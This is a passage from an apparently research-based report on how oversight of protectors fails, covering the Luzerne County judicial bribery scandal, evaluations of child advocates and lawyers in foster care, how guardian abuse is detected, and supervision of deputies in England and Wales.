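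PA Child Care opened in February 2003. According to federal prosecutors, the judges arranged to be paid $997,600 for their part in getting it built, and disguised the payment as a broker's fee. They received $1 million when the owners opened a second centre in 2005, and $150,000 when they enlarged the first in 2006. They also demanded hundreds of thousands of dollars more from Powell. Prosecutors put the total at more than $2.8 million.

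In late 2004 the county approved a 20-year lease of PA Child Care for about $58 million. State auditors later calculated that the county was paying about $2 million a year more than the centre's allowable costs. At that rate, less than a year and a half of overpayment would have covered everything the judges received. Bribing two judges cost far less than winning over each child's parents and lawyer separately would have.

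### Whether the money caused the detentions

Most of the known payments to the judges were for getting the centres built and enlarged, although the press's name for the scandal, "kids for cash", suggests that they were paid for each child. Ciavarella admitted taking money but called it a "finder's fee" and denied that it had influenced his decisions about children.

The commission's figures partly support him. His placement rate (the share of delinquent children he sent away from home) had exceeded the state average every year since 1999, well before PA Child Care opened, and he kept using many other facilities afterward. The share of children who gave up their right to a lawyer was already extraordinarily high in 2002.

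| Year | Children waiving a lawyer in Luzerne County | Statewide |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 54.8% | 7.4% |
| 2003 | 50.2% | 7.9% |
| 2004 | 50.2% | 4.8% |

Ciavarella was probably a harsh judge who ignored children's rights before anybody paid him. He believed in "zero tolerance" and visited schools to tell pupils he would send them away if they misbehaved. Judge Arthur Grim, whom the state's Supreme Court appointed to review the cases, found that Ciavarella knew he was breaking the law. A higher court had reversed him in 2001 for denying a 13-year-old a lawyer, and he had told a newspaper, "I'll never do it again."

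But the money gave him a strong reason not to stop. A probation official who arranged placements testified that when PA Child Care opened, the chief probation officer told him to "just fill the beds." Prosecutors alleged that Ciavarella and others pressed probation officers to change recommendations from release to detention. The payments also secured things that harshness alone would not have, such as the lease and the closure of the county's centre.

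The commission heard from some of the children. A 16-year-old girl with no record made a rude gesture at a police officer and spent eight months in two facilities. A 13-year-old boy who pushed his mother's boyfriend and threw a piece of steak at him spent 48 days in placement, although he had a lawyer. Ciavarella also held a "fine court", where he locked up children who couldn't pay, including an 11-year-old who owed $488.50. The probation department's fiscal officer objected that it made no sense to spend $200 a day on detention to collect $400.

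In 2003 Ciavarella ordered 330 placements, 22% of Pennsylvania's total, in a county with less than 3% of the state's people. His placement rate was only about twice the state average, which explains only part of the gap. If these figures are comparable, the county must also have been finding children delinquent at more than three times the usual rate for its population. That fits the testimony of Basil Russin, the chief public defender, that schools and parents had begun handing difficult children over to the police and that "everybody loved it."

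The spending on detention also harmed foster children. Chester Muroski, the judge who handled abuse and neglect cases, testified that it was using up the money for services that helped families get their children back. Some children therefore stayed in foster care longer while their parents waited for parenting classes or drug treatment.

### Why the other officials stayed silent

Prosecutors, defenders and probation officers watched these hearings every week. Prosecutors have a professional duty to make reasonable efforts to ensure that defendants know about their right to a lawyer. The two assistant prosecutors who testified were new to the job when they were sent to juvenile court. They learned its practices from colleagues and assumed that the waivers children signed before the hearing were enough, although state rules required the judge to question each child in court.

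One of the prosecutors, Samuel Sanguedolce, also said the results hadn't alarmed him because people in court mostly saw Ciavarella's successes. Parents came back to thank the judge for saving their children from drugs, but those who thought he had ruined their child's life didn't return.

The public defender's office had too few lawyers, and Russin assigned "a portion of one" to juvenile court, about four hours a week. When that lawyer told him that many children had no representation and hadn't properly waived their right to it, Russin replied that the office wouldn't go looking for clients. The detention centres weren't paying him, but every extra child would have added to a workload the office already couldn't handle.

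Probation officers had more to gain from silence. They attended parties and overnight outings as guests of the facilities that held the children, and no policy forbade gifts. They also worked for the court, under judges who punished opposition. When Muroski threatened to hold officials in contempt over the missing services, Conahan moved him to criminal court within days. Richard Gold, a state official who questioned the county's detention figures in 2007, received a formal reprimand.

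The Judicial Conduct Board, which investigates Pennsylvania's judges, had less excuse. In September 2006 it received an anonymous eight-page complaint that listed 33 accusations against Conahan, with names, dates and case numbers. The board's chief counsel took seven and a half months to tell the members about it. He recommended a full investigation, but in June 2007 the board postponed the matter and never returned to it. The chairman had not taken part in the discussion because he had business ties to Conahan. The chief counsel admitted that the complaint had "fallen through the cracks" but said there was nothing sinister about this.

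The board may have become used to dismissing complaints. It closed 621 in 2008 and dismissed 93% of them after a preliminary inquiry, mostly because unhappy litigants had sent it matters that belonged in an appeal. If most complaints are baseless, staff can easily treat a detailed one like the rest.

Nobody appears to have bribed the prosecutors, the defenders or the board. The judges needed them only to stay silent, and inexperience, overwork, fear and delay were enough to keep them silent.

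The lawyer-waiver figures could have exposed the judges much sooner. The state's Juvenile Court Judges' Commission, which advises juvenile judges and collects court statistics, had the data but left it out of its annual reports. Its director, James Anderson, testified that statistics alone would not have raised an alarm, because someone would have had to study individual cases. That may be true of placement rates, since some counties have more serious crime, but it is much less convincing for a court where children waived their right to a lawyer at roughly six to ten times the state rate.

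### Vacated cases, sentences and compensation

In October 2009 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court threw out nearly every juvenile case that Ciavarella had decided from 2003 to May 2008, about 4,000 cases, and ordered the records erased. The child had appeared without a lawyer in 1,866 of them, but the court also threw out cases where the child had a lawyer, because it couldn't trust any of his decisions. The order was probably right, but some of the children had committed violent crimes, and their victims lost protective orders and compensation.

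In 2011 a jury convicted Ciavarella of racketeering and other crimes but acquitted him on many counts. A judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. Conahan pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and got 17 and a half years. Powell and Mericle received much shorter sentences.

In 2022 a federal judge ordered the two former judges to pay $206 million to nearly 300 people, including children they had harmed. The award included $100 million in punitive damages, and he based the compensation on $1,000 for each day of wrongful detention. The victims are unlikely to collect more than a small part of the money.

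Conahan moved to home confinement in 2020 because of the pandemic. In December 2024 President Biden commuted his sentence, along with those of about 1,500 other people who had been in home confinement. Many victims were angry because the White House had presented the commutations as a reward for rehabilitation.

### When the overseer gains from the abuse

Public payers often failed to look closely at the treatment centres, but in Luzerne County the state did. Gold's state office, which paid for most of the child welfare system, found that PA Child Care had made a 28% profit in its first ten months. It asked the county to wait for a full audit before approving the lease, but the county went ahead. PA Child Care then asked the court to stop the state from releasing what it called trade secrets. Conahan granted the request and sealed the case, and the state had to suspend its audit until a higher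 court reversed him nearly a year later.

People who want courts to monitor guardians more closely generally assume that the court has nothing to lose by finding abuse. In the deterrence model, an overseer who shares in the gain has a reason to keep anyone from acting on a complaint, so giving this overseer more staff or power could make matters worse. Conahan's broad authority over the court let him close a rival facility, seal a lawsuit and transfer a colleague.

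Removing the two judges seems to have helped quickly. David Lupas, who took over the juvenile court in May 2008, reported 65 placements for 2009 by October, compared with 219 in all of 2007. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 80, a fall of more than 60%. Lupas had been the county's chief prosecutor for most of Ciavarella's years in juvenile court and hadn't noticed that children were appearing without lawyers, but as a judge he made sure that every child had one. The fall in placements is good evidence that a few dishonest people can cause most of the harm, although the publicity and the new rules probably contributed to it.

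Treatment centres are harder to fix, because a new manager will face the same daily rate and the same cost of an extra night-time worker, and the state agency will still need the bed. The commission described Luzerne County's corruption as an aberration in Pennsylvania, and bribes on that scale are probably rare. Daily rates are legal and common, so they could easily harm more children than bribery does, even if most centres paid this way are honest.

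## Whether a second advocate helps: guardians ad litem, volunteers and lawyers for children

Many of the children in Luzerne County's juvenile court had no lawyer. A common remedy for failures like this is to appoint someone else to speak for the child. This second advocate can visit the child and tell the judge what the caseworker left out. But the child usually can't choose or dismiss the second advocate either, so that person could be captured too.

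### Wishes and best interests

In abuse and neglect cases, federal law requires the court to appoint someone, not necessarily a lawyer, to recommend what would be best for the child. *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children* (Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes lawyers in Washington State who argued for what the child wanted, and lawyers in Georgia who did a mix of this and arguing for what would be best for the child.

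Suppose a ten-year-old girl wants to go home to her mother, who has started drinking again. A best-interests advocate would probably tell the judge about the drinking and recommend foster care. A lawyer who argues for the girl's wishes would ask the judge to send her home, perhaps with a grandmother visiting every day, and generally couldn't repeat what the girl had said in confidence about the drinking. The judge might not learn how dangerous the home is if the girl has only the lawyer, and might never hear a good argument for sending her home if she has only the best-interests advocate.

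The girl can also notice a disloyal lawyer more easily. She can tell if her lawyer asks for the opposite of what she wanted, but not whether a best-interests advocate thought hard about her or copied the caseworker's report. A baby can't give instructions, so a lawyer for a baby has to decide what to argue for.

Older children may want to be heard more than they want to decide. For *Expediting Permanency*, Zinn and Slowriver (2008) interviewed 21 young people who had experienced foster care in Palm Beach County, Florida. One said the adults "should ask me and then go on from there."

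### Why volunteers can look harmful

A Seattle judge started the first CASA programme in 1977 because he wanted more information about the children in his court. By 2005 there were 948 programmes serving an estimated 226,204 children, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *National Court–Appointed Special Advocate Program*.

The national CASA association commissioned Caliber Associates' *Evaluation of CASA Representation* (2004), which compared 432 children who had a volunteer with 2,399 who didn't, all from a national survey of children in contact with child protection agencies. Among children whose cases had closed within 18 months, 89% of those with a volunteer had spent time in care away from home, compared with 18% of the others. Among children in care whose cases were still open, 13% of those with a volunteer had gone home, compared with 50% of the others.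 The two groups didn't differ significantly on 15 of 16 measures of development and well-being.

Richard Wexler, who runs a group that campaigns against removing children from their families unnecessarily, said the volunteer programme "does nothing to actually improve the lives of children" and may harm them, according to Youth Today's *An Evaluation of Volunteers Courts Controversy* (2004). But judges had tended to assign volunteers to the children at greatest risk. Caseworkers rated 40% of the children with volunteers as at severe risk, compared with 14% of the others.

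An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk children, and having a volunteer raises a child's chance of going home from 30% to 35% for high-risk children and from 70% to 75% for low-risk ones. The judge gives volunteers to 80 of the high-risk children and 20 of the low-risk ones. Of the 100 children with volunteers, 43 go home, compared with 62 of the 100 without. Because of selection bias, the volunteers look harmful in a raw comparison even though they helped both groups.

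Caliber Associates had adjusted its results for age, earlier abuse, caseworkers' ratings and other factors, but concluded that the groups still weren't comparable. One good reason is that many of the children with volunteers were already in care at the survey's first interview, a few months after the report of abuse, and a volunteer who arrives after a child is removed can't have caused the removal.

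Caliber Associates also found that later outcomes, such as removal, predicted which children had volunteers. It called this strong evidence of selection bias, because an outcome can't affect an earlier appointment. That argument is much weaker, since the same pattern would appear if volunteers caused removals.

CASA officials rejected the unfavourable results but promoted the finding that children with volunteers received more services (an average of about 6, compared with 5 for children without volunteers). As Youth Today pointed out, both findings came from the same comparison. If the groups weren't comparable, neither finding is strong evidence of what volunteers achieve.

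### A larger comparison in Texas

*The Effect of CASA on Child Welfare Permanency Outcomes* (Osborne, Warner-Doe and colleagues, 2019) used records on 31,754 foster children in Texas and a method called inverse probability weighting. In the invented example, this method would count each of the 20 high-risk children without a volunteer five times and each of the 80 with one 1.25 times, so that each group represents all 100 high-risk children. After the same correction for the low-risk children, 55% of children with volunteers go home, compared with 50% of those without, which matches the true five-point benefit.

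Osborne and colleagues found that children with volunteers were less likely to reach "permanency", or leaving care for a lasting home with parents, relatives or adopters. They were less likely to return to their parents, but those who didn't return were more likely to be adopted.

The method can correct only for recorded differences. If judges appoint volunteers to cases that worry them for reasons that aren't in the database, the weighting won't correct for those reasons, however large the sample. *Who gets a CASA volunteer?*, a related study of 32,349 Texas children, looked for the factors that predict an appointment. Knowing those factors should reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

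LaValle, the president of Dallas CASA, replied that volunteers advocate for services and don't decide how or when a child leaves care. That is formally true, but in Caliber Associates' data judges accepted all of the volunteer's recommendations in 61% of cases, so volunteers probably do influence these decisions. A better defence is that it is sometimes right to keep a child away from a dangerous home. The Texas results give good reason to doubt that volunteers speed up permanency, but they don't show that the children were worse off.

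At least one early study did assign volunteers at random. According to Caliber Associates, this 1991 study by Abramson looked at a programme for mostly Hispanic children and had at most 209 participants. Among open cases, 6.7% of children with an advocate had a plan of foster care, compared with 28.9% of those without one, and more had a plan to return home. But among closed cases, children with an advocate were less likely to be living permanently with parents or guardians and more likely to have been adopted. The small sample makes the difference hard to interpret.

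### Lawyers in Palm Beach County

Since 2001 the Legal Aid Society of Palm Beach County has run the Foster Children's Project, which gives young foster children their own lawyers. In 2007 each lawyer had a caseload of about 35 children, and the project cost roughly $4,900 a year for each child it was representing.

Zinn and Slowriver found an unusually good comparison group. Legal ethics rules barred the project from representing 132 of the children referred to it, because Legal Aid had already represented a family member, for example in a parent's divorce. The exclusions didn't depend on how difficult a case was, so these children should resemble the 1,201 the project did represent. But the comparison children were nearly two years older on average, which the analysis adjusted for, and families that had already needed a lawyer may differ in other ways.

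The table shows the rate at which the project's children left care, as a multiple of the rate for the comparison children. Zinn and Slowriver calculated these multiples from the state's database and again from a smaller sample of court files.

| Way of leaving care | Court files | State database |
|---|---|---|
| Any permanent home | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| Adoption or guardianship | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Long-term custody | 1.73 | 3.53 |
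| Return to parents | 1.23 | 1.02 |

The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. The two sets of records also differed on how a quarter of the children left care, so the first row is more reliable than the others.

Zinn and Slowriver concluded that the project's children were more likely to be adopted but "no less likely to return home". The second part doesn't quite follow from an unchanged rate of going home, because faster adoption takes some children out of care before their parents are ready. Suppose that, of every 100 children in care, 20 a year go home and 10 are adopted. If those rates continue, two-thirds of the children eventually go home. If adoption becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rate of going home stays the same, only 42% do. The real effect is probably much smaller, since most children who go home do so before adoption is possible.

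### Training lawyers in Washington and Georgia

Orlebeke and colleagues ran the largest experiment in this field. They randomly assigned 264 lawyers, who represented 4,274 children, either to receive training or to carry on as usual. The training began with a two-day course on skills such as understanding the child's world and assessing safety. For about two and a half years afterwards, the trained lawyers could attend quarterly group meetings and coaching sessions. Courts appointed lawyers from lists that alternated between the two groups, so neither should have received harder cases.

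Overall, children whose lawyers had the training were no more likely to reach permanency than children whose lawyers did not, and they moved between placements about as often. In Washington, among children whose lawyers joined the case during the child's first six months in care, those with trained lawyers were 40% more likely to reach permanency within those six months. There was no such effect in Georgia.

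The Washington result could be real, since lawyers there attended far more of the training and their clients were older and better able to say what they wanted. But Orlebeke and colleagues compared permanency in two states and two periods. If the training did nothing, four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one apparent effect. Also, about half the children were still in care when the study ended.

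Every child in this analysis had a lawyer at some point, so the trial tested better training and can't show whether a child needs a lawyer at all. Trained lawyers reported some changes in their work, such as more contact with foster parents, but QIC-ChildRep, the federally funded centre that designed the training, found no measurable increase in advocacy for what the child wanted. It suggested that lawyers in Washington were already doing this, and that many children in Georgia, where the average client was six, were too young for it.

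Training may still matter more than a law degree. In a 1986 experiment that Caliber Associates describes, trained volunteers and law students did about as well as trained lawyers, and all three groups spent more time on their cases than untrained lawyers did. NACC's *CEO's Message* (2026) reported that lawyers with its specialist certificate know more law and advocate better. But NACC, an association for children's lawyers, runs the certification programme, and good lawyers may be more likely to apply.

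### Washington's partial right to a lawyer

Washington has since tested whether having a lawyer helps at all. A state pilot gave lawyers to 434 children in two counties. Partners for Our Children's *Evaluation of the Washington State Children's Representation Program 2025* (2025) compared changes in those counties with changes in two others, and found that children with lawyers were 45% more likely to go back to their parents and had 30% fewer placements. These effects are large, but with so few counties, a new judge or a better-run agency in one of them could explain much of the difference.

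In 2021, after the pilot, Washington gave all children aged eight to seventeen in these cases a right to a lawyer. By October 2025 the programme had reached 20 of the state's 39 counties and served 3,220 young people. The legislature has delayed it in the other 19 until 2030 or later, and in King County, which includes Seattle, until 2032. Partners for Our Children, a research centre at the University of Washington, planned to report its first results from the wider programme by summer 2026.

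### How a second advocate can be captured

None of these studies set out to measure capture, but they describe several conditions that make it more likely. In the Georgia trial, judges agreed to enrol the lawyers who practised in their courtrooms, and nobody asked the lawyers themselves. Lawyers who rely on a judge for work may hesitate to annoy that judge by asking for more hearings. But most lawyers in the trial earned less than a fifth of their income from these cases, so they could afford to lose appointments more easily than a professional guardian.

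Washington reduces this dependence by hiring children's lawyers through its Office of Civil Legal Aid, an independent agency in the judicial branch. Even there, one lawyer had 130 cases. Someone working 2,000 hours a year could spend about 15 hours on each, compared with 57 hours at Palm Beach's caseload. The office moved the excess cases to other lawyers over three months.

Volunteers have no fees to protect, but they may spend little time on each case. Those in Caliber Associates' data recorded an average of 3.2 hours a month per case, including about 44 minutes with the child. The average was 2.7 hours for African American children and 4.3 for other children. A third of volunteers recorded no time with the child. Caliber Associates thought this unlikely and suspected poor record-keeping, and CASA directors said their volunteers gave much more time. In the 11 programmes with the best records,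 the average was 3.9 hours, including a little over an hour with the child.

A volunteer who hasn't met the child has to rely on the caseworker's file. The judge then hears the agency's view twice and may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

The organisations behind the volunteers have interests too. In 2004 the national CASA association got $12 million of its $14 million budget through the Justice Department, so it had a strong reason to show that its programme worked. But it commissioned the Caliber evaluation, and NCCPR (2019), Wexler's group, says Texas CASA commissioned and paid for the study by Osborne and colleagues. An organisation that cared only about its funding would probably have avoided such studies.

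The Palm Beach project's funding could have influenced what its lawyers argued for. The Children's Services Council, a local public body, began funding the project to move children into permanent homes faster. The Legal Aid Society of Palm Beach County's *Child Advocacy Projects* still gives permanence within 12 months as the goal. The lawyers officially argue for what their clients want, but the first clients were three or younger, so someone else had to decide what they would want when the funder had already chosen a goal.

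Some social workers told Zinn and Slowriver that the project rushed to end parents' rights. One said it "doesn't seem like Foster Children's Project really believes that people can change." Judges and lawyers defended its methods as a normal part of establishing the facts. Cases involving the project had 46.5% more legal motions than the comparison cases, and judges didn't deny a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra motions had merit. A quick decision is often good for a small child too. But lawyers who pursue the same goal for every child risk repeating Rebecca Fierle's mistake of applying one rule to people with different needs.

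### What a good study would measure

The best way to avoid selection bias is to assign advocates at random. Michael Piraino, then head of the national CASA association, told Youth Today that judges wouldn't accept this because they want volunteers for all the most serious cases. Caliber Associates suggested randomizing in places with waiting lists. If there are 50 volunteers for 100 children, half the children will go without anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose. Washington could draw lots to decide which of its waiting counties go first.

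The study would need about 1,600 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share with a good outcome. It would need more if each advocate served several children. Abramson's study was far too small to detect a rise of that size reliably.

Studies shouldn't use permanency as the main outcome, because a court can achieve it quickly by sending a child to the wrong home. A better measure would be whether the child was safe and still in the same home two years after leaving care. Partners for Our Children plans to measure outcomes including placement moves, school results and time spent as a runaway, but mentions new abuse or neglect petitions only as a possible addition. Researchers should also ask the children whether they met their advocate and whether the judge heard what they wanted.

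To detect capture, researchers could record the caseworker's recommendation before the advocate makes one, then track how often the two disagree and whose view the judge accepts. A low rate of disagreement wouldn't prove capture, because the caseworker may usually be right. To find out, independent reviewers could assess a random sample of the cases without seeing either recommendation. If the reviewers often disagreed with the caseworker where the advocate hadn't, the advocate probably wasn't much of a check on the caseworker.

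## How abuse by protectors comes to light

A second advocate is one of several people who might notice that a protector is failing. Court officials told Teaster and colleagues that they learn of possible abuse by guardians in four main ways: guardians' own reports, complaints, adult protective services and court visitors. All four have serious gaps. In most of the cases described so far, the first known warning came from the person at risk or someone close to them, and it usually took years to have any effect.

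### Four ways a court can find out

Abuse by guardians comes to light mainly through the reports they file with courts. Forty-one states require a yearly report on the ward's well-being, as Diane Robinson and Grace Haviland explain in Campbell, Holtzclaw and Keller's *Trends in State Courts 2025*. Guardians who hear nothing back often assume that nobody read the report, and courts receive the same one year after year with only the date changed. Tompkins, Connors and Robinson (2024) compared each state's report form with the National Guardianship Association's standards and found that most states don't collect thorough information.

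One state's electronic system flags guardians who report no contact with the ward for over a year. This could identify an overwhelmed relative who answers honestly, but a guardian with something to hide will probably report some contact.

An official in another state called complaints "the best way to catch" abuse, because so much of it is hard to see in an annual report. But few states have a formal complaints procedure. In one that does, anybody can complain using a form on the courts' website, and the judge may hold a hearing or decline to act. By an informal estimate, the state's seven regional monitors each get a couple of complaints a month, or about 170 a year in total. An official in a different state admitted that the public has trouble finding that state's form.

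Most complaints don't lead to a finding of misconduct. In one state with its own fraud investigators, about 230 of 1,800 allegations against professional guardians (13%) did. Most of the violations were technical, though the worst included theft and manslaughter. Some complainants are wrong, and many are angry relatives. But a complaint can also fail because investigators can't gather enough evidence, as happened with the early warning about Donna Bogdanovich. Even when a complaint succeeds, the process can be slow. In 2025, California's licensing bureau took more than two years on average to get from a complaint to the suspension or loss of a licence, according to CalMatters.

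Adult protective services often don't tell the court about a suspect guardian. In one state, an official said the agency can't tell from a report whether the suspect is a guardian. None of the officials mentioned the police contacting a court about a guardian. But in another state, adult protective services files about half of the requests for a court to review a guardianship.

Court visitors can see things that never appear in a report, but most states don't send them once a guardian is in place. The National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report* lists regular visits and vigorous review of reports among the areas that still need improvement. It warns that its findings may be too positive, because the courts that answered the survey may be better than average.

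### Who raised the alarm in the known cases

The table shows the earliest recorded warning in seven cases, though there may have been earlier ones. It also gives the time, sometimes approximate, from that warning to the first action that did much to stop the harm.

| Case | First known warning | Time to effective action | What forced the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| April Parks | The Norths' daughter, to the court | About 2 years | Local reporters and a police inquiry |
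| Rebecca Fierle | A psychiatrist, to the hospital | 2 to 3 months | A daughter's email to the court |
| Donna Bogdanovich | Complaints to the licensing bureau | About 10 years | A victim who went to the police |
| Britney Spears | Spears, to a lawyer she consulted | 13 years | Her public testimony, with pressure from fans and reporters |
| Luzerne County judges | A 13-year-old's appeal to a higher court | About 8 years | Federal criminal charges |
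| Texas foster care | Studies and internal audits | About 19 years | A lawsuit on the children's behalf |
| Yvonne Murphy | A court examiner, to the judge | Several years | A different judge |

Only two of the seven warnings, those about Murphy and Texas foster care, came from routine oversight. In both cases the people who could have acted on the warning didn't.

Fierle's case moved fastest, partly because Florida already had an alliance of county clerks' offices that investigates professional guardians. One of its investigators interviewed the witnesses and obtained the hospital's records, according to the Orlando Sentinel, but the investigation came too late to save Steven Stryker.

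In Luzerne County, families turned to the Juvenile Law Center, a legal charity in Philadelphia, which in 2008 asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to intervene. The court refused in January 2009. Federal prosecutors charged the two judges later that month, and the court then agreed to take up the matter.

The police became interested in Parks in June 2015, after she moved eight wards out of a care home without notice and left unpaid bills behind, according to KTNV reporter Darcy Spears (2015). By that summer, KTNV had been investigating the guardianship system for almost a year, according to *Boulder City police investigate guardianship cases* (Bauman, 2015). Press coverage also prompts people to voice complaints they already had. After the Las Vegas Review-Journal described a guardian accused of draining nearly half a million dollars from a ward's estate, the chairman of the county commission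 received dozens of calls, according to the Las Vegas Sun.

These cases can't show which channel uncovers the most abuse, because they don't include abuse that stayed hidden. Victims with relatives who speak up are probably overrepresented. Suppose 100 abused wards have attentive relatives and another 100 have nobody, and that the abuse comes to light for 40% of the first group and 4% of the second. Relatives would then appear in 40 of the 44 known cases, even though only half of the victims had attentive relatives.

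Known scandals probably also make routine oversight look worse than it is. If an auditor notices the first missing $500, the court may quietly replace the guardian, and no reporter will write about it.

### What happened when teachers stopped seeing children

Child protection offers better evidence of what happens when witnesses are no longer around. According to federal figures for 2019, people who met the child through their work made about two-thirds of reports of child abuse and neglect. School staff made about a fifth of all reports, more than any other group.

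Schools closed in March 2020. The economists Baron, Goldstein and Wallace estimated that Florida received about 15,000 fewer allegations in March and April than it otherwise would have, a 27% drop, and attributed most of the drop to the closures.

Many of the 15,000 missing reports would probably not have been confirmed, because investigators confirm teachers' reports less often than those from the police. It is also unclear whether abuse itself rose or fell. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that emergency departments saw fewer children for abuse or neglect in 2020, but about as many as before needed admission to hospital. This suggests that serious abuse continued while milder cases went unseen. However, some studies of children's hospitals found fewer severe cases too.

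Children in institutions meet fewer outsiders. The official figures on abuse there may also be unreliable, as the monitors' disagreements with state investigators in Texas suggest.

Adults under guardianship usually have nobody like a child's teacher, who sees the child most days and doesn't work for the parents. Care-home staff see residents every day, but a guardian often pays the home and can move the ward elsewhere, so the home has a reason not to report the guardian.

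### Wards with nobody to visit them

ProPublica reported that New York Guardianship Services, a company with about 400 wards, placed one woman in a rat-infested house in Queens for years, took $450 a month from her small income, and ignored her complaints. The house often had no heat, which any relative who visited in winter would have noticed.

The court's examiner was supposed to review her case, but four years of reviews were missing from her file. New York sets a deadline for guardians to file their annual accounts but none for examiners to review them. Examiners earn a few hundred dollars per case each year and rarely see a ward in person. The company called ProPublica's story inaccurate without giving details, and said examiners scrutinise its reports.

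Some guardians cut wards off from their friends and relatives. Stryker's friend Linda Lanier said Fierle refused to let her visit him. Lanier learned of his death only after she sent flowers to the hospital.

Iris Hecker, a fiduciary in California, took control of the money and health care of Betty Stagnaro, who was 93 and had dementia, under a private agreement without automatic court oversight. The licensing bureau found that Hecker had isolated Stagnaro from her friends while hiring people to keep her company. Companions hired by a fiduciary are less likely than friends to report her. Hecker told CalMatters there was "no impropriety", but agreed to surrender her licence.

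At Parks's sentencing, the court heard about a storage locker that held several urns of her clients' ashes, according to KTNV's *Disgraced former Nevada guardian sentenced to serve up to 40 years*. Either these clients had nobody to collect their ashes, or Parks hadn't made sure their families got them.

### Visits, private interviews and open files

Visits can reach people who are unable to complain, but only if they happen often enough. If a visitor comes every three years, as in one state Teaster and colleagues describe, abuse that lasts a year has a one-in-three chance of overlapping with a visit. If the visitor recognises only half of ongoing abuse, the chance of catching it falls to one in six. With yearly visits, that chance would be one in two. Unannounced visits should work better still, because a guardian who expects a visitor can clean the house and fill the fridge.

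In Nashville, social services workers visit wards, read their medical records, and interview their guardians and doctors. In a county in another state, teams led by the district attorney send social workers to check on every adult ward. Neither programme seems to have published how much abuse it finds, and nobody appears to have compared announced with unannounced visits. A court could make that comparison cheaply by choosing at random which guardians are told of a visit in advance.

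The most useful figures on private interviews come from Nevada, where a lawyer talks to each person before the court appoints a guardian. The Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada first asks clients whether they know about the petition. Some do and are happy to have a daughter's help, while others say they have never met the petitioner.

In 2021 the center defeated 25% of guardianship petitions in Clark County, mainly because the person didn't need a guardian, according to Bloomberg Government's *Guardians' Abuses Persist as One State's Easy Fix Goes Unmatched* (2023). Its guardianship unit costs $3.2 million a year and had 2,907 open cases, including those of children. That works out to about $1,100 per case, a tenth of what Parks charged one ward in fees. But the 25% comes from the center's own annual report, and some of those petitions might have failed without the center's help. The interviews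 also take place too early to catch a guardian who starts stealing later.

Outsiders can find abuse too if they can read the court files. Rick Black, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for guardianship reform, told Bloomberg Government that he could investigate cases in Nevada because the files there are public. Some courts elsewhere seal their files, and others make people come to the courthouse to read them on paper. Opening the files completely would expose wards' illnesses and savings to swindlers. One state avoids some of this risk by keeping bank statements, account numbers and sensitive medical information confidential.

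California's counties also have civil grand juries, panels of citizens who can inspect local government without waiting for a ward to complain. In 2026 one found deficiencies in Riverside County's public guardian's office. The county replied that it had changed, or would change, scheduling and training, according to *Changes Made in Public Guardian's Office After Grand Jury Report* (2026).

### Automated screening

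Software can check every report, which few courts have the staff to do. Robinson and Haviland knew of no court using AI to monitor guardianships in 2025, but said at least two states were working on it. They consider AI low-risk for checking arithmetic, detecting identical reports or missing answers, and picking out cases for a person to review, but high-risk for suggesting decisions to a judge or answering guardians' questions. Neither state seems to have published results.

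Many courts would first need more basic software that tracks each guardianship until it ends. The State Justice Institute's *Guardianship & Technology* (2025) describes new technical standards for such systems.

A harder problem is that nobody knows which warning signs predict abuse. The National Center for State Courts' *Monitoring Guardianships* explains that no statistically validated tool for assessing risk exists, and that the usual red flags come from "anecdotal experiences". Those experiences come from cases already caught, so software based on them will tend to find similar abuse, such as crude theft. Late paperwork is one possible warning sign. CalMatters found that fiduciaries disciplined for serious offences had often filed late or incomplete statements before, and Hecker had done so for nearly a decade, but that doesn't show how many honest fiduciaries file late too.

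AI could also help guardians deceive the court. Guardians who used to resubmit last year's report with a new date can now have a chatbot write a plausible new one in a minute, so a check for identical reports will catch fewer of them.

Courts could test which flags work by fully auditing a random sample of guardianships, including those that raised no flags. Auditors would check bank records and talk privately with each ward. If 2% of guardianships involve serious abuse, a sample of 500 would include about ten cases. That is too few to train a model on, but if the existing flags had missed eight of the ten, the court would know not to rely on them.

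## How England, Japan and Australia supervise guardians

American courts usually supervise the guardians they appoint, and few have much staff or money for it. England and Wales give the work to a separate agency. Japan's courts supervise guardians themselves but limit how much of a ward's money a guardian can access. Australian tribunals often appoint a state agency as guardian. If weak supervision is a main cause of abuse, abuse should fall when supervision gets stronger. Only Japan has published figures that come close to testing this.

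### A separate agency in England and Wales

The Court of Protection appoints a deputy for someone who can no longer make decisions and hasn't already chosen an agent. The deputy may be a relative, a solicitor or a local council. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), part of the Ministry of Justice, supervises the deputy. The *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026, 5.6% more than a year earlier.

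The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) decides how closely to supervise each deputy. Deputies normally get general supervision, but some who manage small sums get a lighter level with a lower fee. The fee for either level comes out of the protected person's money. Every deputy must file a yearly report on their decisions and the money they handled. Solicitors and other paid deputies may also have to fill in a separate form about their fees, according to OPG's *Deputy annual report forms*.

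In 2025–26, OPG received these reports an average of 31 working days after the reporting period ended, within its target of 40. Staff took 22 working days to review them, missing their target of 15. OPG is doing fairly well compared with Clark County, Nevada, where two guardians in a row filed nothing for five years without the court noticing.

OPG also sends visitors to check on people and, where necessary, sends medical specialists to assess their capacity. It commissioned 10,647 visits in 2025–26, down from 12,388 the year before. Some of these were to people without a deputy, so visitors saw at most about one in six people with a deputy.

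The court usually requires a deputy who manages money to take out a security bond, with the premium paid from the protected person's funds. If the deputy steals or loses money, the court can call in the bond. The insurer then pays the protected person and can try to recover the money from the deputy. A bond helps the victim even if the deputy has spent everything, but it does nothing about neglect, isolation or high court-approved fees.

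Anyone can report a concern to OPG. It received 13,183 in 2025–26 and accepted 3,645 for investigation. Investigations took an average of 198 working days, against a target of 70. At the end of the year 3,224 were still open, about 13 months' work at the current pace. OPG's oversight ends when the person dies, so some of these people will probably die before OPG finishes investigating their case.

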